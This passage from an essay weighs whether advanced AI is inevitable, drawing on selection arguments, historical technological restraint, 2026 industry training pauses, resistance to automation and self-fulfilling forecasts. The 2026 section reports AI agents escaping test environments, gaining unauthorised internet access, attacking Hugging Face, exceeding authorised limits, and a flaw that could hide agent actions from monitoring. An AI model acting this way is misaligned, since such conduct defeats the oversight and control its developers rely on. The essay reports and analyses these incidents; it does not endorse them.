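Here z is a trait, such as willingness to break rules, w is the number of copies a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The sign of the covariance depends on conditions that the equation does not specify. If systems that break rules leave more copies, the covariance is positive and rule-breaking spreads. If customers abandon such systems or courts fine their owners heavily enough, the covariance is negative and the trait dies out.

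The speed at which new generations of systems appear also affects how long people have to respond. Suppose 1 per cent of systems break rules, and their numbers grow by 20 per cent in each generation while the others grow by 10 per cent. The rule-breakers become half the population after about 53 generations. If a generation lasts a year, people have about half a century to respond, but if it lasts a month, they have less than four and a half years. In either case, a penalty that cut the rule-breakers' growth below 10 per cent would reverse the trend.

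One of Hendrycks's examples fits the reassuring outcome fairly well. Internet Explorer lost its dominance because people found it slow and insecure and moved to browsers such as Chrome, so selection favoured what users wanted. Hendrycks would answer that an AI can also spread by merely appearing useful, which is the main point in dispute. Selection works against people when buyers can't tell good systems from bad ones, or when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer.

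The argument also relies too heavily on the word "selfish". Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whatever the system intends, so an AI that takes someone's job often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, applies the word to an AI that helps people build cleverer but less understandable AI. Systems that are selfish in this sense could spread throughout the economy without any of them resisting being switched off. Showing that they would seek power requires a further argument about what such systems are designed and trained to do.

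Hendrycks doesn't claim the outcome is certain. He says unprecedented coordination between countries and companies could prevent the competition that selection depends on. He also proposes regulation and limits built into the systems.

### Technologies that people held back

If competition always overrode restraint, people would never hold back a useful technology. But a technology can go unused because it isn't worth having, so an apparent case of restraint is a counterexample only if the technology would have been worth using.

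**Human reproductive cloning.** Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, after 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning. In 2018 researchers in China announced that they had cloned monkeys, which removed one technical reason to think human cloning impossible, yet nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Cloning people would bring little practical benefit, because infertile couples have other treatments and a cloned soldier or engineer would take as long to grow up as anyone else. Still, some people pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone a dog, and a few would surely pay more to clone a child. Bans and moral revulsion have therefore probably helped prevent human cloning, though they faced hardly any competitive pressure.

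**Supersonic passenger flight.** Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde also burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary airliners, and few people could afford the fares. It failed mostly because of poor returns, but political choice made those returns worse by closing routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Air forces kept their supersonic aircraft because speed is useful in combat. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, as companies were again hoping to make such flights profitable.

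The pressure was much stronger with biological weapons. The United States gave them up in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built a huge programme. The United States did not rebuild its arsenal even after defectors revealed this, although a simple reading of Dafoe's mechanism implies that it would have had to. One reason was that germs are unreliable on a battlefield. Another was that the United States had nuclear weapons, so falling behind in biological weapons did not threaten its survival.

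These cases show that people do not always build what they can. They are weaker evidence about advanced AI, which would be useful to almost every company and army. The closest parallel is biological weapons, where one side continued to hold back even though the other cheated, because being behind did not put it at serious risk.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, which allows a more direct test. After an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that one kind of training stopped for two weeks and that the largest planned run resumed on 28 August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier*, compared the moment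 to a yellow flag in motor racing, when all the drivers must slow down behind a safety car. The AI companies had no formal agreement, as he noted, so nobody could have penalised one for overtaking.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after the unauthorised internet access described earlier. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. They found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI says it fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.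 Neither organisation had verified OpenAI's repairs.

OpenAI also withheld a finished model. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI released its successor, version 6.2, two months later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions the release in *AI #196*, his Thanksgiving issue, and in *AI #197* he judges the model more intelligent but less useful in many ways. Neither the release nor his assessment shows whether OpenAI had solved the problem that kept version 6.1 back.

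Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an accident. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it would postpone the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, or later if security had not improved enough. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued. At the start of December, Anthropic's delay was still in force, but OpenAI's two pauses had ended.

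The political response was mixed. Some employees of AI companies had asked for a slower pace, but Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Senators were calling for action, according to Thezvi's November issue. At the end of that month, Amodei was still asking for a federal law, arguing that only a law could make every company comply.

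As with supersonic flight, poor returns might explain part of the restraint. According to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (Világgazdaság, 2026), a Hungarian business report, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which only 27 per cent went to serving paying customers. The rest, about $6.5 billion, went to training, research and free users. Slower development could therefore please shareholders, and Anthropic had been listed on the stock exchange for less than two weeks when it announced the delay. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) makes a similar argument about the industry. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' view that a slowdown would protect the leading companies from smaller ones trying to catch up.

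These motives are plausible, but the pauses are still informative. If caution can be profitable, competition discourages it less than Vinge assumed. It would be more revealing if a company held back while clearly losing customers to a rival that did not.

The pauses are evidence against the strongest form of inevitability, because companies in a fierce race stopped when no law required them to. They are also modest evidence for its weaker forms, because they were short, each company acted alone, and OpenAI was soon training again. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, an 11-day pause is about an eighth of a doubling and a six-week pause is a little under half.

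Whether a longer slowdown is possible depends partly on China, since the usual objection is that Chinese companies would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* argues that this objection is weaker than it looks. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models' answers, published techniques and leaked ideas. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from it.

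The argument works best for delays in releasing models. ChinaTalk concedes that limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the American lead. A complete stop would presumably eliminate it eventually, because competitors could keep advancing and overtake the American companies. But six weeks is only about a fifth of the estimated lead, so American companies could pause for longer than they have without losing it.

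Some proposals made in 2026 address secret adoption. OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested that companies could use the measure to pace their progress. Perplexity is easy to compare, but it covers only the early stage of training, and companies would report it themselves. Amodei proposed independent assessors with the same access as an employee, who would make cheating harder. If such checks worked, companies would have less reason to assume that their rivals were racing in secret.

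### Resistance and slow adoption

People outside the companies also react to AI. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) that forecasters leave this out. He criticises two accounts of gradual catastrophe. One is gradual disempowerment, as described by Kulveit and colleagues. The other is a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation and economic disruption, accumulate until society collapses. Both describe feedback between parts of society, but Jedlička argues that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and none that would slow it down.

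He names several things that could do so:

- **Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe about AI. Workers who blame AI for lay-offs may organise against it, even if bad management was the real cause.
- **Conflict.** English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to obtain rules on AI.
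- **Differences between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so people might lose influence in one place and keep it in another.
- **Psychological resistance.** People who feel that something is taking away their freedom often try to restore it.

Companies and politicians reacted to the agents' break-ins in 2026, which supports his view to some extent. But a break-in is easy to notice, whereas in gradual disempowerment each step looks sensible and nothing obviously goes wrong.

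Kulveit and colleagues could make a stronger reply. Jedlička acknowledges that they consider revolt and expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. Strikes work when employers need workers, and revolutions often succeed when soldiers refuse to shoot. If machines replace both workers and soldiers, the resistance Jedlička expects would weaken as the danger grew. His own example of the machine-breakers fits this reply. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and hanged more than a dozen, and the machines remained in use.

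So the dispute is largely about timing. Resistance could change the outcome while companies and states still depend on people, but it might achieve little afterwards. Jedlička accepts that a revolt could fail and strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an upheaval interrupted them. His critique therefore adds possible futures without showing how likely any of them is.

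The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to doubt that AI will displace people. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give people time to adapt. They reject determinism and think ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted access can keep AI under control.

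They also dispute the idea that competition rewards recklessness, because a product that its owner can't control is usually a bad product. The history of self-driving cars supports their argument. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, after a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a street in 2023. Their more cautious competitor, Waymo, kept expanding. Competition favoured safety here, though crashes on a public street are far easier to see than a slow loss of control.

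The best-known reply is *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the writer Scott Alexander and the group that published *AI 2027*. They point out that many professionals started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. They also argue that AI could transform AI research inside a few companies before the rest of the economy changes much.

Evidence since then supports each side on a different point. Software releases have risen far less than coding activity, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, where the slow spread of AI through the economy gave no protection. Slow adoption also helps less against Kaczynski's kind of dependence than against a sudden takeover. Americans took decades to build cities where most people need a car, and building them slowly didn't make them easier to change.

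### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A reflexive forecast changes what happens because people act on it. Jedlička uses the classic example of a bank run: if enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail.

A forecast that powerful AI is inevitable can work in the same way. Suppose a company or country has to choose between racing and holding back, and values the results as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

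| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival will race, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p. Holding back is better when p is less than one third. A forecast that raises p from 20 to 50 per cent therefore makes racing the better choice. If the rival believes the same forecast, both will race and the forecast will look correct, although each would have preferred that both hold back.

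If racing against a rival who holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the forecast makes no difference. Competition leaves no choice only in this case, and even then a law or treaty could change the payoffs. People who call the AI race inevitable usually assume these payoffs. If Fisher and Severini are right that the belief itself creates much of the pressure to be first, the race is more like the version in the table. Dotson (2015) argues that citizens also learn from everyday experience to see certain technologies as unavoidable, so the belief need not come from a forecaster.

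A mistaken belief partly drove the race to build the atomic bomb. American leaders started their project largely because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. By then the project had its own staff, budget and uses, so the work continued even after the forecast proved wrong.

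Warnings about a technology can lead people to build it, just as promises can. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they worried about Google controlling advanced AI. Former OpenAI employees who were concerned about safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Both groups thought somebody more careful should lead the field, and each added a competitor to it.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", in which people expect a technological singularity so strongly that their response redirects AI before the singularity arrives. He adds that people might also ignore the warnings.

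A warning that works can look like a false alarm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, partly because industry could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost. Scientists later calculated that without the limits, about two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065. They could estimate this because they understood atmospheric chemistry. Nobody has a comparable model of how societies respond to AI, so if companies slow down and no disaster follows, people will probably still disagree about whether the danger was real.
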